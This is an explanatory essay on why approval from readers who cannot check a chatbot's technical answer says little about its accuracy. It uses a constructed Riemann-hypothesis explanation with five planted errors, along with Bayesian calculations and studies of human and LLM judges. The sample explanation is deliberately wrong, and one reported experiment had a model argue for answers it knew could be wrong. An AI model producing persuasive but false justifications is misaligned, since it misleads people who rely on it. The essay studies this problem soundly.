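# Checking a chatbot's technical answer when you cannot judge the subject yourself

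## A fluent explanation of the Riemann hypothesis, and what its reader can judge

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude will explain almost any technical subject in ordinary language to anyone who asks. Many of the people who ask do not know the subject, but they still have to decide whether to believe the answer, and they usually decide by reading it. The checker is the person or program that judges whether an answer is correct. Here the checker is the person who asked, who does not know the subject.

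Fluency is how clear, well organised and confident an answer sounds, whether or not it is true. Accuracy is the share of an answer's claims that are true or, for a set of answers, the share of the answers that are true. A reader can judge fluency from the text alone, but accuracy depends on facts outside the text, and in a technical subject the reader may have none of them.

Suppose someone who knows no number theory, the branch of mathematics that studies whole numbers, asks a chatbot to explain the Riemann hypothesis. The reader follows the reply easily and rates it "clear and accurate". The reply below is a sample written for this reference, not real chatbot output, and it contains five errors.

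> Prime numbers are the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. They become rarer as you count higher, and there is no simple pattern for predicting the next one. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that their distribution depends on a single function, the Riemann zeta function. The function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. For every such s, its value is the sum of the infinite series 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ... The most important inputs are the zeros, where the function equals 0. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of its zeros have real part 1/2, so they fall on one vertical line when plotted. The first one above the horizontal axis is at a height of about 21.02. Mathematicians have an excellent formula for estimating the number of primes up to x, and the zeros determine how large its error can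 be. If the hypothesis is true, the error is at most about log x, the natural logarithm of x. The hypothesis is still unproved, though computers have confirmed it for more than 12 trillion zeros and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof in 2000.

Each error concerns a different kind of claim.

| Error | What the sample states | What is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | The series gives the function's value for every complex s | The series works only where the real part of s is above 1; elsewhere the function needs another definition |
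| 2. Qualification | All the zeros have real part 1/2 | All do except the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6, ... |
| 3. Number | The first zero on the line is at height 21.02 | It is at about 14.13; the second is at 21.02 |
| 4. Consequence | The error in the count of primes stays near log x | The bound is of order √x·log x |
| 5. Status | The hypothesis is unproved | A proof appeared in November 2026 |

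### The hypothesis in plain terms

There are 25 primes up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million, so their share falls from a quarter to under 8 percent. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a good estimate of the count in his youth, as Bombieri recounts in *The Riemann Hypothesis*. Near a large number t, roughly one number in log t is prime. At a million, log t is about 13.8, so about one number in fourteen is prime. Adding up these densities as far as x gives Gauss's estimate, written Li(x). When x is a million, Li(x) is about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to a statement about how large that error can become as x grows.

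The sample introduces the zeta function through a series. At s = 2 the series is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., and Leonhard Euler discovered that its running total approaches π²/6, about 1.645. He also found that the series equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p^s), for each prime p, because every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. Anything we learn about the function therefore gives us indirect information about the primes.

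But the series has a finite total only when the real part of s is above 1. At s = 1 it becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, and at s = −2 its terms are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. *Formalizing Zeta and L-Functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gives the exact definition. (Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof.) The zeta function is the only holomorphic function on the complex numbers other than 1 that agrees with the series wherever the real part of s is above 1. A holomorphic function has a derivative at every point. For complex numbers, this condition is so strict that the function's values in one region determine its values everywhere else.

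A calculation at s = 1/2 helps explain the extension. The original series, 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + ..., has no finite total there, but the same series with alternating signs, 1 − 1/√2 + 1/√3 − ..., adds up to about 0.605. Where both series converge, the alternating one equals the zeta function times 1 − 2^(1−s), and the alternating one still converges wherever the real part of s is above 0. At s = 1/2 the factor is 1 − √2, and dividing 0.605 by it gives about −1.46, the zeta function's value at that point.

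The sample's mistake about the series is more serious than it seems. The zeta function has no zeros where the real part of s is 1 or more, and Loeffler and Stoll wrote out the proof of this in Lean. So every zero lies where the sample's definition gives no value, and a reader who took that definition literally would find no zeros for the hypothesis to describe.

The extended function equals 0 at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on). Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because their positions are easy to establish. The other zeros, called nontrivial, have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. The same statement about all zeros would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is −2.

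A complex number can be plotted as a point, with its real part as the horizontal position and its imaginary part as the height. The known nontrivial zeros lie on a vertical line through 1/2, and each zero above the horizontal axis has a mirror image below it. MathWorld's *Riemann Zeta Function Zeros* lists the heights of the first three above the axis as 14.134725, 21.022040 and 25.010858. The first height is an example of a known answer, meaning a correct answer that an expert, a computation or a proof has established in advance, so that a checker can compare other answers with it. OEIS's *A058303*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives this height to more than 100 digits. LMFDB, a database of number-theoretic objects, holds the first 103,800,788,359 zeros above the axis, all with real part 1/2.

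A formula in Riemann's 1859 paper expresses the number of primes up to x in terms of the zeros. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the count. The zero's height determines how fast the wave oscillates, and its real part determines how large the wave grows, roughly as x raised to that power. A real part of 1/2 gives √x, while a real part of 0.9 would give x^0.9, which is some 63,000 times as large when x is a trillion. Bombieri writes that a failure of the hypothesis "would create havoc in the distribution of prime numbers".

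The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in Li(x) stays within some fixed multiple of √x·log x. At a million, √x·log x is about 13,800 and log x is about 13.8. The error there is 130, more than nine times the sample's figure of log x. At a trillion the error is 38,263, nearly 1,400 times log x. Bombieri cites a theorem of John Littlewood showing that the error keeps swinging in both directions to at least the order of Li(√x)·log log log x, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log x. The sample's version of the consequence is therefore false, even if "about" is read generously.

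Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four machine checks of the proof found no errors.

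### How the errors differ

Competent writers make errors 1 and 2 too. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, an August 2026 article in *Scientific American*, Howlett told readers that any input to the zeta function produces an infinite sum. Howlett also wrote that Riemann wagered that the output is zero only when the real part is exactly 1/2. Both statements can be defended as simplifications, because the article is about a different result, a larger proven share of zeros on the line, and a reader who wants the gist of that result loses little by not hearing about the zero at −2. But a simplification and a mistake can have identical wording, and a lay reader has no way to tell which one they are reading, or even that the statement is inexact.

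Even specialists can overlook an exception. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean, it excluded the trivial zeros but not s = 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean's conventions assign one, and nobody had worked out what it was. Had it been 0, the formal statement would have been trivially false, and disproving it would have shown nothing about the Riemann hypothesis. Two other mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, noticed the omission. Loeffler and Stoll then showed, by what they describe as a lengthy and delicate computation, that the value is about −0.98, so the original statement was correct. The version that Alpöge's proof establishes excludes both the trivial zeros and s = 1, according to *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the proof.

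The wrong height is a different kind of error. 21.02 is the entry just after the correct one in the right list, and it has the right number of decimals, so nothing in the sentence looks wrong. The error about log x is similar, because "log x" and "√x·log x" look much alike to someone who has not used logarithms. But the second quantity is a thousand times the first when x is a million, and a million times the first when x is a trillion.

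Error 5 was true a month earlier. Howlett was right to report on 12 August that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) was also right to warn on 20 November that "a claimed proof is not yet an accepted proof". The certification came a day later. A chatbot trained on texts written before then will probably keep calling the hypothesis unproved unless it searches for newer ones. Good references can also be out of date. The OEIS entry that gives the correct height of the first zero also quotes an older book calling the hypothesis "the most important unsolved problem of mathematics". Bombieri, whose account corrects the sample on the series, the trivial zeros and the size of the error, describes the problem as open.

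### What the reader can judge

The reader who wrote "clear and accurate" was well placed to judge whether the explanation was clear, because that depends on the reader's own experience and not on knowledge of number theory. The reader can also judge the tone, which is calm and free of boasting, and the order, which runs from primes to the function, then to the hypothesis and its use. The reader may also know what a prime number is, and could then confirm that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 fit the description in the opening sentence, which is correct.

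Completeness is harder for the reader to judge. The sample seems complete because it answers the questions a curious person would think to ask: what the hypothesis states, why it matters and whether anyone has proved it. But a reader who has never heard of the trivial zeros will not notice their absence.

Correcting the sample would barely alter any of these qualities. Changing "21.02" to "14.13" would not affect how the prose reads, and putting √x in front of log x would hardly affect it. Correcting the definition and the list of zeros would make the text slightly less fluent, because the first correction adds an extension that is awkward to explain and the second adds an exception that interrupts the main statement.

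As for the second word of the rating, the sample makes about fourteen separate claims, of which nine are true, an accuracy of roughly 64 percent. Someone who split the sentences differently would get a slightly different figure. To calculate any such figure, the reader would need independent verification, which means establishing whether a claim is true without relying on the answer being judged. The reader could look up the height of the first zero in the OEIS, which would settle one of the fourteen claims, but rereading the sample, however carefully, does not count as independent verification.

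## Why approval from someone who cannot verify is not evidence of accuracy

The reader who rated the Riemann explanation "clear and accurate" had read it but checked nothing. There is a short argument that a friend who saw the rating would be mistaken to take it as a reason to trust the explanation. In this argument, an answer counts as correct only if all its claims are true.

1. The reader's verdict depends on the answer only through features that the reader can perceive.
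2. Those features are equally common in correct and incorrect answers.
3. A verdict is evidence that an answer is correct only if the reader is likelier to give it when the answer is correct.

If the premises hold, a reader's approval does not change the probability that the answer is correct. Few people would deny that readers judge by what they can perceive. The premise that perceivable features are equally common in correct and incorrect answers is empirical, and most of the objections concern it.

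### The premises

Someone new to a subject can see an answer's length, tone, order and references, and can notice when it conflicts with something they already know. But they cannot see the error in "21.02", because "14.13" would seem just as plausible to them. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess chatbot answers, tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were not credible or relevant. One student in *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), asked to evaluate a chatbot's output, wrote "It explained the concept well". The study classifies this remark under accuracy, but it is mainly evidence that the answer was clear.

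In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) present a mathematical model in which a defendant's guilt or innocence affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence. Given the same evidence, a juror is therefore exactly as likely to convict an innocent defendant as a guilty one. The text of a chatbot's answer is the reader's evidence, so if a true text and a false one make the same impression, the reader is equally likely to approve either.

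The claim that these features are equally common would have been less plausible before language models, when polished writing took skill and effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before the mass adoption of language models, workers who tailored an application closely to the job put in more effort, and that effort predicted successful completion. One standard deviation more tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. After mass adoption, tailoring no longer predicted whether hired workers would complete the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent after a platform introduced an AI tool for cover letters. That figure measures how employers responded, and they turned to work histories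 instead.

Job applications are only an analogy for explanations of the zeta function, but in both cases a language model can produce polished text with or without knowledge behind it. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Without other signals, users gave fluent false texts an average score of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .43). This result does not prove that there is no difference, so the premise is best read as an approximation that further measurement could correct.

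The remaining premise is a small part of what philosophers call the law of likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if the evidence is more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is.

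The schools of statistics founded on the work of Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson reject the law of likelihood, as does the Error Statistics blog post *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). But the philosopher Deborah Mayo's alternative standard gives the same result here. Her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) holds that a claim gains support only by passing a test that would probably have exposed its flaws. She uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for cases where the method would almost certainly have approved the claim even if it were flawed. A reader who approves nearly every well-written answer is using such a method.

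### The calculation

The acceptance rate is how often a checker calls answers correct. A checker has one acceptance rate for correct answers and another for incorrect ones, and the likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second. The base rate is the share of a chatbot's answers of a given kind that are correct before anyone checks them.

The first two premises make the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers equal. Suppose, for example, that 80 percent of both correct and incorrect answers are polished, and that the reader approves 95 percent of polished answers and 70 percent of the rest, whether or not they are correct. The reader then accepts 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent of correct answers and the same percentage of incorrect ones. The reader has standards and rejects unpolished answers more often, but this doesn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

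To find what an approval is worth, convert the base rate to odds, meaning the probability that an answer is correct divided by the probability that it is not. A base rate of 70 percent gives odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the reader approves 90 percent of correct answers and 90 percent of incorrect ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so approval leaves the odds that an answer is correct at 2.33 to 1 and the probability at 70 percent. Suppose that 140 of 200 answers are correct and 60 are not. The reader approves 126 of the correct answers and 54 of the incorrect ones, so 126 of the 180 approved answers, or 70 percent, are correct.

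If the reader approves only 45 percent of incorrect answers, the likelihood ratio is 2. Approval then raises the odds that an answer is correct to 4.67, and the probability to about 82 percent. The reader approves 27 incorrect answers instead of 54, and 126 of the 153 approved answers are correct.

| Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Likelihood ratio | Probability correct after approval | After rejection |
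|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% | 1.1 | 72% | 55% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 82% | 30% |
| 90% | 9% | 10 | 96% | 20% |

In every row, the base rate is 70 percent and the reader approves 90 percent of correct answers, so the rows differ only in how often the reader approves incorrect ones. In the top row, neither approval nor rejection is evidence of whether an answer is correct. Approving fewer answers would not by itself make approval more informative, because a reader who approved 9 percent of correct answers and 9 percent of incorrect ones would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

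### Exchanging the flawed explanation for a sound one

To apply this argument to a particular verdict, we can ask whether the reader would have rated the flawed sample explanation differently if all five of its errors had been corrected but its tone, order and approximate length had stayed the same.

The reader would probably have called the text "clear and accurate" whether it was 64 percent or 100 percent accurate, because the calm tone and orderly build-up they liked are in both versions. The friend therefore cannot use that approval to tell which version the reader saw.

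Whether approval is evidence of accuracy can depend on the reader and the error. Someone who had seen news of the proof would catch the claim that the hypothesis is unproved. If the opening list of primes had included 9, many readers would have noticed that 9 is 3 × 3. Their approval is some evidence that the text contains no mistake of that sort, but no evidence about the height of the first zero.

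Approval from a reader who rewards fluency can even be evidence against accuracy. The corrected text is slightly less fluent than the flawed one, so such a reader might approve 80 percent of careful texts like the corrected one and 90 percent of texts like the flawed one. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and approval lowers the probability that a text is accurate from 70 to about 67 percent.

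The reader can easily imagine this experiment but cannot run it alone, because writing the sound version requires knowledge the reader lacks. An experimenter with an expert's help can run it by showing each version to people who do not know which one they have.

### A reader who knows a little

Many people who consult a chatbot know something about the subject and can spot the errors in some incorrect answers. For them, the premise that the features they can perceive are equally common in correct and incorrect answers is too strong. Suppose they spot the error in one incorrect answer out of ten and treat the other nine like correct ones. If they approve 90 percent of correct answers, they approve 81 percent of incorrect ones. Their approval then raises the probability that an answer is correct from 70 to 72 percent, so it is weak evidence of accuracy.

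A reviewer's training helps, but it is hard to guess how much. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct outputs. If everything they did not flag counts as approved, they approved 90 percent of the correct outputs and 56 percent of the wrong ones, so a correct output was about 1.6 times as likely to be approved as a wrong one. If 70 percent of outputs are correct to begin with, an expert's approval would raise the probability that an output is correct to 79 percent.

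This also leads to a weaker argument about skilled checkers. Even if their approval is evidence, they cannot say how likely an answer is to be correct until someone has measured their likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely they are to approve a correct answer than a wrong one. Experience alone doesn't provide this ratio, because their own records show only how many answers they approved in total.

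Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, write out the relation for AI models that mark other models' answers. Their version counts failures, but in terms of approvals it becomes:

share approved = b + (a − b) × base rate

If someone accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, the share they approve will be the same no matter how many of the answers are correct. That share therefore gives no information about accuracy.

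Even if someone approves correct answers more often than incorrect ones, their approval total doesn't show how many of the approved answers are correct. A person who approved 153 of 200 answers might have approved 90 percent of the correct ones and 45 percent of the incorrect ones. If 70 percent of all the answers were correct, that would produce the total, and 82 percent of the approved answers would be correct. But the person would also reach 153 by approving 95 percent of the correct answers and 58 percent of the incorrect ones if half of all the answers were correct, and then only 62 percent of the approved answers would be correct. The person's record can't distinguish these cases. Shen and colleagues do so with a small set of answers that humans have labelled reliably, and the same approach works for a human checker.

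Someone confident that they have some skill at judging answers may still say that their approval makes an answer more likely to be accurate. They would be claiming only that the probability goes up, which is a much weaker claim than "this answer is accurate".

### Fluency as a clue to knowledge

People usually write more clearly about things they understand, so it is reasonable to think that fluency tracks knowledge. If it does, fluency is more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones, and a non-expert's approval based on it is some evidence of accuracy, though the strength of that evidence would have to be measured.

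The best-known defence of fluency, the ease with which people process a statement, as a guide to truth is Reber and Unkelbach's *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010). They considered statements people have met before and assumed that repetition makes true and false ones equally fluent. From Bayes' theorem, they derived that the probability that a fluent statement is true then equals the base rate, so fluency does not raise it. They defend relying on fluency because most statements people meet are true. They add that fluency would be an even better cue if false statements were less fluent, but they knew of no evidence that they are.

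One of their examples shows the effect of the base rate. Of 100 repeated statements, 90 are true, and people judge 60 percent of them "true" regardless of the facts. Of the 60 statements judged "true", 54 are true, and of the 40 judged "false", 36 are true, which is 90 percent in both cases. These judgements are right 58 times out of 100, which is better than chance and so meets Reber and Unkelbach's standard for a justified cue. Yet a statement is equally likely to be true whether it was judged "true" or "false".

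Reber and Unkelbach also suggest that people meet true statements more often than false ones, because each truth has many possible false alternatives and none of them is repeated as often. This may well help people judge familiar facts, but it is little use to someone meeting the zeros of the zeta function for the first time, to whom 14.13 and 21.02 are equally new.

A chatbot's tone might also carry some information. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models expressed in words with measures of their internal confidence, such as the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. Across ten tasks, the two were only weakly associated on individual items on average, though the association was better on easier items and for stronger base models. Internal confidence is itself only an indirect sign of accuracy. The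 flawed explanation uses the same assured tone for all fourteen claims, so tone could not have helped its reader find the five false ones.

Even if polish is strongly linked to correctness, a reader's approval might be only weak evidence that an answer is correct. The reader in the earlier example approves 95 percent of polished answers and 70 percent of the rest. If 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of incorrect ones are polished, this reader will approve 90 percent of correct answers and 80 percent of incorrect ones. Approval then raises the probability that an answer is correct from 70 percent to only 72 percent, whereas polish alone would have raised it to 82 percent. Most of the information is lost because this reader also approves most unpolished answers.

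### When the model is usually right

Strong models answer many technical questions correctly, so a person who trusts them will often be right. If 95 percent of a model's answers of some kind are correct, an answer approved by someone who cannot verify it has a 95 percent chance of being correct, and so does an answer nobody has read. That confidence comes entirely from the model's record. If the person presents it as the result of an assessment, others may count it twice, once for the model's record and once for the person's approval.

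How often a chatbot is right depends on whether one counts single claims or whole explanations. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being true and errors are independent, an explanation with fourteen claims has only about a 49 percent chance of containing no errors. A chatbot that is usually right about single facts can therefore still make an error in about half of its long explanations.

A low base rate can outweigh even very good evidence. A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper imagined a pool in which one statement in a thousand is true, a third of the true statements are fluent, and one in a thousand of the false statements is fluent. A true statement in this pool is about 333 times as likely to be fluent as a false one, but only about a quarter of the fluent statements are true.

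### Adding more readers

Someone who distrusts one reader's verdict might ask a hundred readers. A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 supports doing so. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100 percent. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time.

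But keeping voters apart isn't enough to make their judgments independent, because people who never meet can still make the same mistake if they have seen the same evidence. Dietrich and List give the example of wind carrying an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, which convinces every juror that the person is guilty. They prove that as the number of jurors grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches only the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. Majority voting cancels out individual jurors' mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but it can't correct misleading evidence.

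A hundred non-mathematicians reading the flawed explanation all have the same text and the same gap in their knowledge. If each approves sound and flawed versions alike 90 percent of the time, about ninety will approve either version. A larger group would give a more exact estimate of the 90 percent, but the approval rates for the two versions would still be the same. If 70 percent of explanations are sound and nothing in the text reveals which ones, even an ideal reader could do no better than approve everything and be right 70 percent of the time.

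Groups of partly skilled readers are harder to assess. Suppose each reader approves 90 percent of correct answers and 45 percent of incorrect ones. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large group will approve nearly every correct answer and reject nearly every incorrect one. But they might all approve the same 45 percent of incorrect answers because none of them can see the errors. If they also reject the same correct answers, the group's approval is no more informative than one reader's, and an approved answer has an 82 percent chance of being correct. Most real groups fall somewhere between these extremes because different judges tend to be wrong on the same questions, a pattern called correlated errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a theorem for such conditions, which they summarise as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

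Agreement among raters shows that their marks are reliable, meaning the raters would give much the same marks again. Marks are valid if they measure what the raters set out to measure. The hundred readers' marks are highly reliable but not valid as a measure of accuracy.

Two groups of raters can each be reliable yet measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two human panels. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, yet how good the judge looked depended on which panel the researcher used.

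Replacing human raters with AI models does not remove the problem. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician on the same 50 items, and the study concludes that "panel agreement establishes reliability, not validity". *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) likewise warns that two models can agree that a response is balanced when an expert would not.

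AI scores can mislead even when they agree closely with humans. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often uncorrected AI scores lead to false positives, or apparent effects where none exist. For most measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was in the range called "almost perfect", and it returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

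The human ratings themselves may be part of the trouble. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) report in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that evaluators usually pool several ratings of each item into one and treat it as correct. When they compared AI judges of toxic language, this method picked a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose by allowing for several reasonable ratings. The height of the Riemann zeta function's first nontrivial zero has one correct value, so pooling opinions about it is pointless. But competent raters could disagree about whether "all of its zeros have real part 1/2" is an error or a fair simplification.

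### A true answer and a demonstrated one

The reader's approval is not a sign that the explanation is wrong, either. An explanation the reader has not shown to be accurate may still be accurate. Nine of the sample's fourteen claims are true, even though the reader's approval did not demonstrate this.

Mayo similarly distinguishes a claim that is improbable from one that has not been well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, before they regarded its existence as well tested around 2012. Loeffler's first Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, but there was doubt about s = 1 until someone did the computation that settled it. Someone who had approved the statement before then because it looked right would have approved a correct statement without showing that it was correct.

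The exchange test gives the opposite result for "clear", the other half of the rating. The reader would have rated a muddled version differently, so the rating is evidence that the explanation was clear to them. It does not show that they now understand the Riemann hypothesis, since some of what they found clear was false.

The reader can decline to give a verdict on accuracy. Raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) judged the factual accuracy of single sentences. They could research each sentence online and still choose "Can't Confidently Assess", though the researchers asked them to try to avoid that option. Our reader had only the text, and could have written "clear, accuracy not assessed".

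## What experiments show about readers who cannot check

Most of the acceptance rates so far were invented for illustration, but several research teams have measured real ones. They show people a mixture of correct and incorrect AI answers, ask them which ones they believe, and compare their judgments with the known answers. The results let us calculate likelihood ratios for real readers.

### Exam problems with five kinds of explanation

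Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The researchers chose the problems so that four answers were correct and four wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

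The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. Everyone saw the problem and R1's answer, and the first group saw nothing else. The second group also saw the reasoning trace, the long working text that R1 produces before its answer, and the third saw a short summary of that trace. The fourth read a one-sided explanation by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had instructions to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong. The fifth read V3's arguments both for and against the answer.

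| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 40.9% |

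Every group did only a little better than a likelihood ratio of 1. If 70 percent of answers are correct to begin with, approval from someone in the answer-only group raises the probability that an answer is correct to 72 percent. Approval from someone who has read both sides raises it to 77 percent.

The two-sided group accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it is not clear why. V3 could write up to 250 words for the answer and another 250 against it, so these participants may have read about twice as much as those with the one-sided explanation. V3's objections also did not always identify real mistakes. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, V3 mostly listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. Palod and colleagues did not test whether objections to wrong answers pointed to the actual error more often.

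### Were the explanations "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, correct or not. Their figures only partly support this, since acceptance rose mostly for correct answers. Compared with the answer-only group, people who read the one-sided explanation accepted 13.6 percentage points more of the correct answers and 3.8 points more of the incorrect ones. People who read the trace accepted 14.6 points more of the correct answers and almost exactly the same share of the incorrect ones.

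Overall accuracy followed the same pattern. The answer-only group judged 53.8 percent of answers correctly, compared with 56.2 to 60.4 percent in the other groups. The researchers call the share of accepted answers that are wrong "false trust". They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it over the answer-only baseline, but in their results it was highest with no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge cannot judge a bare answer.

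The group shown the summary accepted more correct answers than the answer-only group (66.0 percent against 60.4) and fewer incorrect ones (51.0 percent against 54.2). Yet the researchers describe the two-sided arguments as the only condition in which people did better than the answer-only group on both measures.

These differences may be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, and probably wider because each person contributed four of those judgements. Chance could also easily produce the 6.6-point gap in accuracy between the answer-only group and the best groups, and the results include no significance tests. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about whether explanations help or are uninformative.

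The phrase fits better for the participants most like the reader of the Riemann explanation. Before seeing each answer, participants reported whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. The results below are for problems they said they could not solve.

| Shown with the answer | Judgements that were right | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
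| Nothing | 46.7% | 54.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 51.2% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 56.7% | 45.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 57.0% | 48.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 58.9% | 43.9% |

With a one-sided explanation, these people did about as well as chance. If half of the answers they saw were correct, their likelihood ratio was about 0.87, rising to about 1.28 with the full reasoning trace. The two-sided arguments did best among people who thought they might solve the problem given time. Of their judgements, 64.0 percent were right, compared with 47.4 percent for those who saw only the answer. These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so their figures are even less certain.

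Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They found 83 percent of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces, although the one-sided explanations came from a model that had not produced the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer much more often (86.7 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent when they did not), but fewer of their judgements were right (55.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent).

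### Longer explanations

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how sure the reader is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead asked 301 people to estimate the probability that each of 40 answers was correct. The answers came from three older models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

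To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and counted how often the correct answer had received the higher estimate. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own probabilities for their answers, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached readers through the text.

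In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both scores are lower than in the ordinary condition, probably because the researchers varied the expressions of certainty without regard to whether the answer was correct.

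This seems to conflict with the exam experiment, where participants made somewhat better judgements when they saw any kind of explanation. Those participants had studied the basics of the three sciences, so some may have been able to follow a derivation far enough to notice a bad step. Steyvers and colleagues recruited from the general public, and most of their participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, these participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time.

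Changing the wording helped. The researchers selected the cases where "I am not sure" accompanied an answer with a low internal probability and those where "I am sure" accompanied one with a high probability. In those cases, readers' estimates distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than they did with the ordinary explanations. But a reader cannot tell whether a chatbot's developer has matched its wording to its internal probabilities.

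### Sources and contradictions

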